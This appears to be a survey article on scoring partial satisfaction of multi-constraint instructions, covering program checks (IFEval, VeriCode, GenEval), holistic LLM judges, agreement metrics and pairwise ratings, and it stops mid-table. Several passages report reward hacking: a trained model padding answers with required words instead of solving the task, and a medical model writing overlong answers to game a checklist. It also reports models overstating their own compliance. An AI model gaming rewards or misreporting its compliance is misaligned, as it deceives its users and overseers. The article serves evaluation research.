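# Measuring partial satisfaction of instructions that carry many constraints

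## What partial satisfaction is and how a score for it is built

People often ask an AI system for something that must meet several conditions, such as a product text of under 100 words that avoids jargon, a function that sorts a list without importing a library, or a picture of two red cups to the left of a plate. An output partially satisfies the request when it meets only some of the conditions, which happens frequently. Anyone who wants to compare systems or train a better one has to decide how much credit to give such an output.

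A constraint is one requirement that a response can meet or fail. In *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) filtered a public collection of conversations with AI assistants, leaving out programming and languages other than English, and found constraints in 30% of the requests they checked by hand. They split each request into a task (what the user wants done), a context (the material to work on) and constraints. For example, "Summarise this paper in at most 150 words" has a task, a context and one constraint.

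### One invitation, five constraints

Suppose a clothing company asks a language model for an invitation to a showing of its new collection. The invitation must have exactly three sentences, keep a formal tone, address retailers, give the date 4 May and use no exclamation marks. The model returns: "We cordially invite you to the presentation of our new collection. The event takes place on 5 May at our showroom. We look forward to your reply."

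A verdict is the decision on one constraint for one response, usually yes or no. This response gets five of them.

| Constraint | What the response has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three sentences | Three sentences | Yes |
| Formal tone | Formal wording | Yes |
| Addresses retailers | No addressee | No (dropped) |
| Gives the date 4 May | 5 May | No (swapped) |
| No exclamation marks | None | Yes |

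A constraint is dropped when the response supplies nothing for it, and swapped when the response supplies something other than what the user asked for. Most scoring schemes don't distinguish the two. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a set of 500 requests with yes/no questions attached, uses the same "no" for a response that breaks a requirement and for one that offers nothing relevant to it. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle label, "partial", but its "no" still covers both violated and missing constraints.

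Some work distinguishes requirements that a model changes from those it drops. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) gives the example of a buyer who needs a car for six people. The model notes the number correctly but then writes five into its search criteria. The paper's taxonomy lists this error separately from facts the model never noted. The distinction also matters in practice because only a changed requirement leaves text to check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which deals with AI-written clinical notes, a model judge scored 0.556 on omissions, where 0.5 is chance, even when explicitly told to report them. The same judge scored 0.89 on content that was present.

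### From five verdicts to a number

The invitation meets three of the five constraints, so it scores 3/5, or 0.6, by constraint. It scores 0 by task, because the company did not get the invitation it asked for. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the task score as the product of the verdicts, each 1 or 0, so it is 1 only if every verdict is 1. For the invitation, the product is 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 × 1 = 0.

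Over a whole test set, these become two rates. The constraint-level rate is the share of all constraints that the responses satisfy. The task-level rate is the share of requests for which the response satisfies every constraint. The task-level rate is usually lower, because a single missed constraint fails the whole request. If a model met each constraint with 90% probability, independently of the others, it would fully satisfy only about 59% of requests with five constraints (0.9⁵). In the test by Ferraz and colleagues, GPT-4, now an old model, met 91.9% of the constraints and fully satisfied 78.8% of the requests.

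Papers compute the constraint-level rate in different ways, which can change the result. Qin and colleagues pool all constraints and take the share satisfied. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese-language test set, computes the share for each request and then averages over requests. If one request has two constraints, both met, and another has eight, four of them met, pooling gives 6/10, or 0.6. Averaging by request gives 0.75, because both requests count equally.

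The names of these rates are even more misleading. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the widely used IFEval test, calls each constraint an instruction, so its "instruction-level" accuracy is the rate per constraint. Ferraz and colleagues use "instruction-level" for the rate per whole request. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the word and uses a soft satisfaction rate (by constraint) and a hard one (by task). A reader who compares two leaderboards by their column headings can easily compare different quantities.

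### Three choices behind any score

To score partial satisfaction, someone lists the constraints, a person or program judges the response against each one, and a rule combines the judgments into one number. Debates about scoring often fail to separate these steps, though changing any one of them alone can change the score.

The first step is to list the constraints, and the score depends on how the list divides them. If the list for the invitation treats "three sentences" and "no exclamation marks" as a single item about format, the response meets two of four items and scores 0.5. If the list keeps those separate but splits the date into a day and a month, the response meets four of six, because the month is right, and scores 0.67. The text is the same in every case, and so is its task-level score of 0.

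Researchers have tried several ways to make the list reliable. Zhou and colleagues start from a fixed catalogue of 25 constraint types, so the list exists before the request does. Qin and colleagues had one subject expert write each request together with its questions, and a second expert confirm that the questions were clear and could not be divided further. Ferraz and colleagues had GPT-4 split real users' requests, then inspected 302 of the results by hand. A model that writes the list can invent requirements or fit them to the answer it is shown. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) guards against this by tying every item to a verbatim quotation from the task and freezing the list before anyone looks at what the AI did.

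Verdicts can come from a program, a person or a model. A program can count the sentences in the invitation and search it for an exclamation mark, but it has no good way to decide whether the tone is formal. For that, researchers use people or a judge, meaning a language model (or, for pictures, a vision-language model) that gives verdicts or scores. *SEQUOR* (2026) simply shows the judge one answer and one constraint, lets it reason, and asks for a final yes or no. Other judges can give partial scores. The template in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) requires exactly 0 or 1 for a constraint such as formatting, but allows any value in between for one such as level of detail.

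The last choice is the rule for combining the scores on individual constraints, usually an average or a product. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) reports the average to measure partial progress and the product to measure whether an output is fully usable. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a request as followed only if the response meets every constraint that applies, but gives the model some reward during training for meeting a few. Researchers also disagree about whether partial success deserves partial credit, and about how to treat constraints that depend on each other or differ in importance.

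### Three views of how to score

The main approaches to scoring differ in how they settle these choices.

Per-constraint checking fixes a check for every constraint in advance, and a program usually runs it. The list, the verdicts and the rule are all explicit, and anyone who repeats the scoring gets the same answer. But the list can include only constraints that a program can check. For the invitation, these are the sentence count, the punctuation and probably the date.

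In holistic judgement, a reader weighs everything at once, without a list, and gives the whole response one score or preference. On the five-point scale that Qin and colleagues used for comparison, a 4 means the response is mostly accurate but may contain slight errors or omit minor details, and a 3 means it lacks critical details or includes inaccuracies. Whether the invitation deserves a 4 or a 3 depends on whether a wrong date is a slight error. Most people would say it is not, since the guests will arrive a day late. A holistic reader can take that into account, which a plain count cannot, but the score alone does not show whether the reader did. Malaquias Jr. (2026), in *Prosa*, objects to holistic scoring partly because a single number hides the reasoning behind it.

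Decomposed verification splits a free-form request into a checklist of yes/no questions, which a model or a person then answers. The checklist can include questions that no simple program could settle, such as "Does the invitation address retailers?", so this approach covers more of what people ask for than programs do. However, the answers depend on the judge, and the checklist depends on whoever split the request.

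In practice, these methods overlap. ComplexIF has one part in which programs check formats and another in which a judge assesses things like tone or audience. A judge can also rate a few broad qualities separately, which falls between giving one overall score and checking a list of yes/no items. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), calls these broad qualities "analytic" criteria and the yes/no items "atomic" criteria.

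Evaluators first judged responses as a whole. When Jiang and colleagues published FollowBench in October 2023, they described the dominant practice as having people or strong models rate a response's general quality, such as its helpfulness or depth, without checking the constraints in the request separately. A few months later, Qin and colleagues listed the usual methods as side-by-side comparisons, overall scores and Elo ratings (a ranking computed from many such comparisons, as in chess). They complained that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems, and that an overall score comes with no explanation.

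IFEval, released in November 2023, raised a different objection, that human ratings are slow and hard to reproduce and that a model's ratings are limited by its ability. It therefore tests only what a program can verify. Chen and colleagues also date the shift to explicit criteria to around 2023, and they add the technical reason that models such as GPT-4 had become good enough to apply the criteria.

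The approach then spread beyond ordinary text. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) applies FollowBench's hard and soft rates to code. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites the 2024 ConceptMix test, in which the success rate of image generators fell from 83% to 8% as the number of requested concepts rose from one to seven. The original text tests have become too easy. Leading models now score near the maximum on IFEval, whose requests mostly carry one or two constraints. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by adding constraints over several turns of a conversation, and the best of the 14 models they tested met all the constraints on 48.4% of the program-checked tasks.

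### How researchers test a scoring method against people

A scoring method also needs testing, usually by having people judge the same responses and measuring how closely the method matches their verdicts. Four measures of this agreement are common.

Raw agreement is the share of constraints on which the method and the person give the same verdict. If a judge overlooks the wrong date in the invitation and gets everything else right, raw agreement is 4/5. This measure is weak because most constraints in most responses are met. In MCJudgeBench, people labelled 555 of 653 constraints "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would agree with them on 85%. Lee and colleagues ran eleven tests of real judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and agreement was higher in only three.

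Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance given how often each says yes, and divides by the most they could have gained over chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Say two raters each answer yes on 80 constraints out of 100. By chance they would agree on 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the judge that always says yes would get, is no better than chance.

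People don't always agree with each other either. Two pools of crowd workers reached a kappa of 0.44 on the responses that Ferraz and colleagues gave them, while pairs of annotators for MCJudgeBench reached 0.81 to 0.93. When human agreement is as low as 0.44, a judge that disagrees with one person is not necessarily wrong.

Macro-F1 measures how well a method handles each label, including the rare ones. For the label "no", precision is the share of the method's "no" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of real failures that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the labels. In the data of Ferraz and colleagues, 81.4% of the constraints are satisfied, so a judge that always outputs "yes" has a raw agreement of 81.4%, but its macro-F1 is 44.9% because its F1 on "no" is zero.

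AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits methods that return a graded score rather than a yes or no. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen satisfied constraint gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Suppose a judge gives the three satisfied constraints of the invitation 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the two failed ones 0.7 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC measures only the order of the scores. A judge that gave 0.95 to every satisfied constraint and 0.90 to every failed one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but with a pass mark of 0.5 it would pass all five constraints, including the two that failed.

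## The case for checking each constraint with a program

A person or a language model that scores the same invitation twice may give it different marks, but a program that counts the sentences in it returns the same number every time. The program also costs almost nothing to run, and a developer knows from a failed check what to fix. Supporters of per-constraint checking accept a narrower range of constraints in exchange for these advantages.

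Asking the model whether it complied also takes little effort, but the answers are unreliable. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) tested eleven models on programming tasks with six constraints each, such as styling a web page without the popular Tailwind library, and checked the code with fixed text patterns. The models overstated their compliance, and sometimes described a constraint correctly in their plans and then broke it in the code. Because each constraint had its own check, Tang could also see that models met over 99% of the conventional constraints and that failures were concentrated among constraints that ruled out a model's usual way of doing things, which an average score would have hidden.

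### Text: one check, strict and loose

IFEval uses the simplest form of this method. Each of its 25 constraint types is a template with blanks, such as "Answer with at most {N} words", paired with a short program that checks the response using the same values. Zhou and colleagues produced 541 requests by attaching one to three constraints to a basic task, using a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and editing the results by hand.

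One of their examples is a request for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". The program compares the end of the response with that phrase. Suppose the model writes a good email and includes the phrase at the end, but puts "I do like the cake" in bold, which adds pairs of asterisks around the words in the raw text. Suppose it then adds one more line, "Hope it helps."

The strict check fails the raw text because the asterisks interrupt the phrase and another line follows it. The loose check runs the same test on eight versions of the response, including the original, produced by making or skipping each of three edits: deleting the asterisks, dropping the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), and dropping the last line. The constraint passes if any version passes. Here, the version with both the asterisks and the last line removed ends with the right phrase, so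 the response passes the loose check.

Most users would probably prefer the loose check here, but it can pass responses that should fail. If the limit is 100 words and the response has 104, the response passes once a six-word first line is dropped, even if the user wanted that line. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. The choice made a modest difference in their tests. GPT-4's task-level rate was 76.9% with strict checks and 79.3% with loose ones, while PaLM 2 S's rose from 43.1% to 47.0%.

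However, a fixed set of 25 constraint types is easy to train for. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) therefore built IFBench, which has 58 new constraints, each with its own Python function. They attached most of these to unpublished requests from real users, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. The constraints are harder and odder than IFEval's. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires every Nth word to be in French.

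An 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from gaps like this that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging, so some of the gap must come from their difficulty.

Programs that check constraints are also useful for training, because they take little compute and give the same verdict each time. Pyatkin and colleagues ran such programs on a model's responses to many requests and rewarded it for the constraints it met. None of the IFBench constraints appeared in the training. The model's IFEval score rose to 92.2% and its IFBench score to 44.6%, so some of what it learned carried over to new constraints.

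### Code: linter rules as constraints

Programmers automated checks like these long before language models existed. A linter is a program that inspects source code for style problems and common mistakes without running it. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, started from the more than 800 rules in Ruff, a Python linter, and narrowed them to 30 instructions called VeriCode. They preferred broad rules to special cases. They also dropped any instruction that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time with no loss of working code, because it would hardly separate good models from bad ones.

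The set covers coding style, program logic, documentation, error handling and the use of libraries. For 27 of the 30 instructions, the verifier runs Ruff. The other three need custom tests, which search the text for patterns or analyse the syntax tree, a representation of code as nested parts (such as a condition inside a loop inside a function).

One instruction limits each function to a maximum number of branches, by default two. Every "if", "elif" (else if), "else" or "for" counts as a branch, as do a few other constructions. Suppose a user wants a function that labels a temperature cold, mild or hot, and the model writes:

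```
if t < 10:
    return "cold"
elif t < 25:
    return "mild"
else:
    return "hot"
```

The verifier sends the code to Ruff with only the branch rule, PLR0912, switched on and the limit set to two. Ruff counts three branches and reports a violation, so the verdict is a fail. The model could have passed with this version:

```
if t < 10:
    return "cold"
if t < 25:
    return "mild"
return "hot"
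```

This has two branches and gives the same labels. With a limit of three, both versions would pass. Zhong and colleagues adjusted values like this limit to turn 30 instructions into hundreds of constraints of varying difficulty.

Another advantage of code is that programs can also check whether it does its job. SWE-IF runs unit tests alongside the VeriCode checks. These tests call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. There is no equivalent test for a product text or an invitation.

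### Images: a detector, a colour check and some geometry

A program can't search a picture for the word "apple", so *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses existing vision models to turn the picture into data that a program can check. Its 553 prompts are short and follow templates. Each specifies one or two objects, two to four objects of one kind, or objects with particular colours or positions.

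Given an image generated from the prompt "a photo of a white toilet and a red apple", an object detector called Mask2Former looks for both objects, draws a box around each one it finds and traces its outline. If either object is missing, the image fails. To check the apple's colour, the program crops the image to the apple's box, paints everything outside its outline grey, and passes the result to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP compares the crop with "a photo of a red apple", "a photo of a green apple" and so on, and the best match must be red. The program checks that the toilet is white in the same way.

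For a prompt about position, the program compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. For a prompt about number, it counts boxes. The detector tends to report too many objects when an image contains several of the same kind, so Ghosh and colleagues count only detections with a confidence of at least 0.9, instead of the usual 0.3.

GenEval passes an image only if everything in the prompt is right, and otherwise records the reason for the failure. *LEDGE* (2026), a study of how image systems correct their own mistakes, found that all 3,802 failures from four image generators fell into five types: a missing object, an extra object, a wrong colour, a wrong position, or the absence of the object that a position refers to. A record such as "expected handbag≥4, found 2" can become an instruction to an image editor to add two handbags.

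Ghosh and colleagues also compared GenEval with human judgments of 1,200 images, each judged by five people. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIPScore, which gives a single number for how similar an image is to its prompt, reached 80% agreement overall but trailed GenEval by 22 percentage points on counting. At launch, GenEval was therefore nearly as good as another person, though it had known problems with cases such as overlapping objects of one kind, objects with holes, and clip art.

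### GenEval's drift from human judgement

GenEval gives repeatable verdicts, but their accuracy depends on the detector and CLIP, and both learned from older images. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, tested whether the verdicts still held up. They generated an image for each of the 553 prompts with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, and had three people judge every image. These are the results for six of the generators, in percent:

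| Image generator | GenEval's score | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of people's for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. At the time, papers were reporting improvements of two or three points as progress. Because the error varies between generators, GenEval can also rank them in the wrong order. It puts Gemini 2.5 Flash Image below Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people put it above both.

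Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to a change in the images. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table in a different style, the detector labeled it a bench, so GenEval marked the dining table as missing. GenEval would probably also fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the bounding boxes of the two objects overlap too much.

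*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) presents a system that edits or redraws an image until it meets the prompt. GenEval failed 227 of the system's images, and the paper reports an audit in which GPT-5.5 rechecked them. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (83.7%) met the requirements, including all 19 images that had failed prompts for just one or two objects. The auditor was a model rather than a person, and all the images came from one system. The audit also covered only failures, so it gives no estimate of how many bad images GenEval passes. But its result fits the human scores, which also suggest that GenEval now fails many good images.

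Defenders can reply that the fault lies in an old detector, not in the method. Ghosh and colleagues designed GenEval so that others could replace each part as better models appeared. *SANEval* (2026) uses an open-vocabulary detector, which can look for any object named in words, not only those on a fixed list. Four experts audited 24,012 of its detections and traced each false one either to the detector or to the models that interpret its output, so it is clear which part needs replacing. But they checked only objects that the detector had reported, so the audit could not find objects it had missed, and missing objects is GenEval's typical mistake.

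EPIC's own checker, which combines a newer detector with colour, position and depth checks, shows the same tendency. In an audit by GPT-5.6 Sol, 91.7% of the constraints the checker marked as satisfied were satisfied, but it recognised only 61.8% of all satisfied constraints. Still, when Mun and colleagues replaced it with a vision-language model, the system's estimated task-level rate on a newer test fell from 71.5% to 63.7%, and the number of model calls roughly tripled. A strict checker suits this job because a wrong "no" only leads to another attempt, while a wrong "yes" ends the work too early. In a benchmark, however, a wrong "no" makes the score too low.

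Upgrading the detector also weakens one of the main arguments for programs, because the same image can then get a different verdict. Maintainers of image benchmarks have to choose between keeping a checker that drifts and updating it, which makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Text and code benchmarks largely avoid this problem, because counting words or branches does not depend on how the writing looks. Drift is therefore a serious objection to GenEval but a minor one to IFEval or VeriCode.

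### Tone

Programs can't judge constraints like the formal tone of the invitation, which is the most obvious objection to using them. Zhou and colleagues reply that the standard for a constraint such as "write with a funny tone" is unclear. If readers disagree about what is funny, no method can give a verdict that everyone should accept, and leaving the constraint out is more honest than giving it a precise-looking number.

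This is a good reason to keep tone out of a benchmark for counting and formatting. It is a weaker reason to call the result a measure of instruction following, because users do ask for a certain tone and can often tell when it is missing. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that many real constraints have no easily verified answer, and that their own can seem unnatural. For example, one requires ten palindromes in the response, which few people need.

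A more practical reply is to combine programs with a judge, as ComplexIF does. *VerIF* (2025) does this in training. With both, the trained model fully satisfied 84.5% of IFEval's requests, compared with 76.2% without the programs and 74.7% without the judge. On CFBench, the broader Chinese test set, the model scored 72% with both, 73% without the programs and 59% without the judge. So the programs helped a lot on IFEval, which is scored by programs, but made no real difference on CFBench. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that the judge contributes more than the programs once constraints go beyond format.

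### Relevance and constraints met in letter only

A response can also pass every check and be useless. One training request used by Pyatkin and colleagues poses a maths problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and adds several constraints. The response must have at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections. A model trained too heavily on the programs' results repeated the required words in bold, over and over, and did not attempt the problem.

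This is an extreme case, but the same training also lowered the general quality of ordinary answers, which Pyatkin and colleagues measured with AlpacaEval 2. As a remedy, they tried adding a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. A response that earned credit from the programs got a bonus of 1 if the reward model also rated it well, and lost 0.5 if not.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
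|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on the programs' verdicts | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on verdicts and the reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The remedy restored most of the lost quality but erased about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Some conflict between quality and following the constraints is unavoidable when the constraints are this odd. For example, the best one-sentence summary of a text is unlikely to consist of words that begin with successive letters of the alphabet.

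Evaluators can also refuse credit to a useless response. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred language models, uses IFEval's scoring but gives zero to any response that is incoherent, repeats itself excessively or is in the wrong language, however many constraints it satisfies. The flower-shop response would score zero under this rule. A program can detect repetition or the wrong language fairly easily, but incoherence is harder to detect. The rule also would not exclude a fluent answer to a different question.

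Code can also pass a check without serving the constraint's purpose. VeriCode's branch limit is meant to make functions less complex, but the two temperature functions make the same two comparisons, and the one that passes just leaves out the word "else". A defender of program checks can fairly say that the user asked for at most two branches and got them. If the user wanted simpler code, the constraint was a poor way to ask for it, and it is at least clear what the program tested.

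### Whether success survives a rewording

IFEval tests each request in one wording, so a pass may depend on details that should not matter. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), Dong, Zhang and colleagues first noticed this with word limits. The small model Qwen3-8B could meet a limit of "at most 600" words but fail many of the same tasks when the limit was "at most 610".

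IFEval++ adds nine close variants to each of IFEval's 541 requests. Three variants rephrase the request, three add a harmless, unscored constraint, and three change a value or the setting, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a case only if it passes all ten versions. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the original requests to 78.4% on this measure, a relative drop of 18.3%. The worst of the 46 models, Qwen3-0.6B, fell by 61.8%, from 58.0% to 22.2%. The order of the models also changed. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval and 7th on IFEval++.

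These drops look worse than they are, because passing all ten versions is harder than passing one, even if rewording does no harm. If GPT-5 passed each version with a probability of 95.9%, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. Its actual rate is higher, at 78.4%, so its failures cluster in certain cases. The study shows that a pass on one wording is weak evidence of a pass on the next, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on a model for a particular kind of request. It doesn't show that IFEval overstates how often GPT-5 succeeds on a typical request.

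IFEval++ scores its variants with IFEval's own programs, which gives defenders of these checks a strong reply. The weakness was in the choice of requests, and adding more requests can easily fix it. The checks also helped Dong and colleagues build the new test. They gave a language model the source code of each check and asked it to find requests that did not match it. The model caught 898 of 900 deliberately flawed requests. It also found flawed and ambiguous items in the original IFEval, which they corrected before testing the models.

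## The case for judging the response as a whole

Like the flower-shop response, an invitation can meet its constraints and still be useless. One could read, "Esteemed retailers, the date in question is 4 May. Our new collection comprises garments. We remain respectfully yours." It has three sentences, a formal tone, an addressee, the right date and no exclamation marks, but a reader sees at once that it doesn't invite anyone to anything. The list's writer could add an item requiring an actual invitation, but the next strange response would need another. People who favour holistic judgement expect such additions to continue indefinitely, because coherence and usefulness belong to the response as a whole.

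A reader can also weigh demands against each other. If the company wants the invitation to be brief but also to explain how to reach the showroom, a good writer compromises a little on both. A reader can decide how much each demand matters after seeing the response, as with the wrong date in the original invitation, while a rule that combines separate verdicts has to fix in advance how much each one counts.

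Finally, judging the response as a whole avoids the errors that splitting a request can introduce. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses ChatGPT to split image prompts into questions. For the prompt "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", the method produced "is the someone talking angrily?" and "is the someone talking on the phone?" The prompt describes two people, and the questions don't make clear which one they refer to.

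### One score against a sum of small credits

An experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supports this view. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. A judge scored each practice answer against a checklist, and training pushed the model towards higher-scoring answers. The researchers kept the checklist's wording fixed and changed only the scoring method. In one version, the judge gave a verdict on each item, and the score was a weighted sum of the verdicts. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave the answer a single score.

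A different model then marked the answers against criteria written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The model scored 54.1 before training, 26.0 after training on the sum, and 36.7 after training on the single score. In a sum, a reminder to drink water can count as much as the right decision about urgent care, and it is much easier to produce. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

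This is better evidence against adding up item scores than for using an overall score. Even with the single score, the model ended well below where it started. Giving credit only when every item in a related group was met, without rewording the items, worked nearly as well (34.9), and in science neither change recovered much. The physicians' criteria are also a checklist, so the evidence for judging answers as a whole depends on separate criteria.

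Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal, in which judges with the checklist preferred the trained model and judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to checklists that leave out important ways to fail, as a supporter of holistic judgement would predict.

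### A direct score

In direct scoring, the judge receives the request, the response and a scale, and returns a number. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale of 1 to 10 and converts the score to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a judge gives the original invitation, with the wrong date and no addressee, 6 out of 10. The company can conclude that the judge found it mediocre, and better than an invitation that the same judge gave a 4. But it can't tell whether the judge noticed the wrong date. An invitation with the right date and a slangy tone might also get a 6, but would need a different correction. The original invitation also meets 60% of its constraints, but the match with its score is a coincidence. A judge that gave most weight to the date could have given it a 2 without being wrong.

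The score also depends on how the evaluator asks for it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. On average, the judges' mean ratings were only 0.11 points away from people's on a seven-point scale. However, changing only the scale, for example by replacing 1 to 7 with −3 to 3, could shift a judge's bias by up to 0.93 points. Rating one sentence is easier than weighing five constraints, so these figures probably understate the problem for complex requests. Direct scores are safest when used to compare responses rated with the same judge, prompt and scale.

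### Choices between two responses, and ratings

A judge can avoid scales by choosing between two responses to the same request. Suppose a second model writes an invitation with the right date and addressee, but in four sentences. The company would almost certainly prefer it to the original, and nobody has to decide whether it deserves a 7 or an 8. Judges sometimes favour a response because of its position, so evaluators often ask twice, reversing the order the second time. A choice gives even less information than a score, since it doesn't show how much better the preferred response is or whether either is usable.

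Many such choices can produce a ranking of systems. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, asks people to enter a request, compare the responses of two anonymous models and vote. The Bradley-Terry model then turns votes like these into ratings. It gives each system a positive strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A should win 75% of their comparisons. A program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to a logarithmic scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of about 191 points corresponds to a 75% win rate.

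This partly answers the complaint by Qin and colleagues that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems. Voters don't have to compare every pair. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, the model predicts that A beats C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

The prediction assumes that a single number can describe each system's strength, which is questionable when requests have many constraints. Suppose A usually beats B because of its tone, B usually beats C because it keeps to length limits, and C usually beats A because it gets facts right. If the favored system wins two thirds of the time in each pairing, and every pairing gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each system in every pairing. A rating also averages over everything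 voters happened to ask, so a highly ranked system may not follow constraints faithfully.

### A probability of "yes" for images

For images, Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore, which treats the prompt as one question. The evaluator inserts the prompt into a fixed template, gives the question and the image to a vision-language model, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to the answer "Yes":

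VQAScore(image, prompt) = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

For the prompt "two red cups to the left of a plate", an image scores 0.7 if the model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.7. An image with one cup or with blue cups should score lower, but the score does not show which error the image contains.

The probability a model assigns to "Yes" is more informative than its written answer. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, said yes to 80% of one set of questions whose correct answer was no. A model with this bias may still assign "Yes" a higher probability for a good image than for a bad one. VQAScore, which uses this probability, did better than methods that split the prompt when both used the same underlying models. It did so both on captions with swapped words and in agreement with people. The method also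 extends easily to video, where Lin and colleagues average the score over frames.

### Polished answers to a different request

The main worry about holistic judges is that a good impression can hide a failure to do what the user asked. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a test for this with 419 pairs of responses. Only one response in each pair follows the instruction, and 319 of the pairs are deliberately misleading.

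To make most of the misleading pairs, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction and found or generated a similar one with a different meaning. For the invitation, that might be a request for a press release about the same collection. A weaker model answered the original instruction, and usually a stronger one answered the other. The press release would probably read better, but it would not be an invitation. The team then discarded the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, and checked and corrected the rest by hand.

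Experts agreed on 95% of a sample of the misleading pairs. GPT-4 picked the faithful response in 73.1% of cases with a plain prompt and 82.8% with the best one, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model trained on human preferences picked it in only 38.0%.

These results are now old, and *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest judges have nearly saturated LLMBar. Small judges still struggle. *VERA* (2026) reports that a method for periodically updating judges raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 59.6% to 65.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 57.1% to 70.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

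Wen and colleagues also built a harder test of 842 requests, with an average of 5.4 constraints each. For each request, one model wrote eight responses, and people or existing scripts decided which constraints each response met. A response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. The judges then ranked the responses. Kendall's correlation measures how well their order matches the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. In the table below, "whole" means the judge compared complete responses in pairs, and "list" means it gave a verdict on each constraint in a prepared list.

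| Judge | One message: whole / list | Several turns: whole / list | System prompt: whole / list |
|---|---|---|---|
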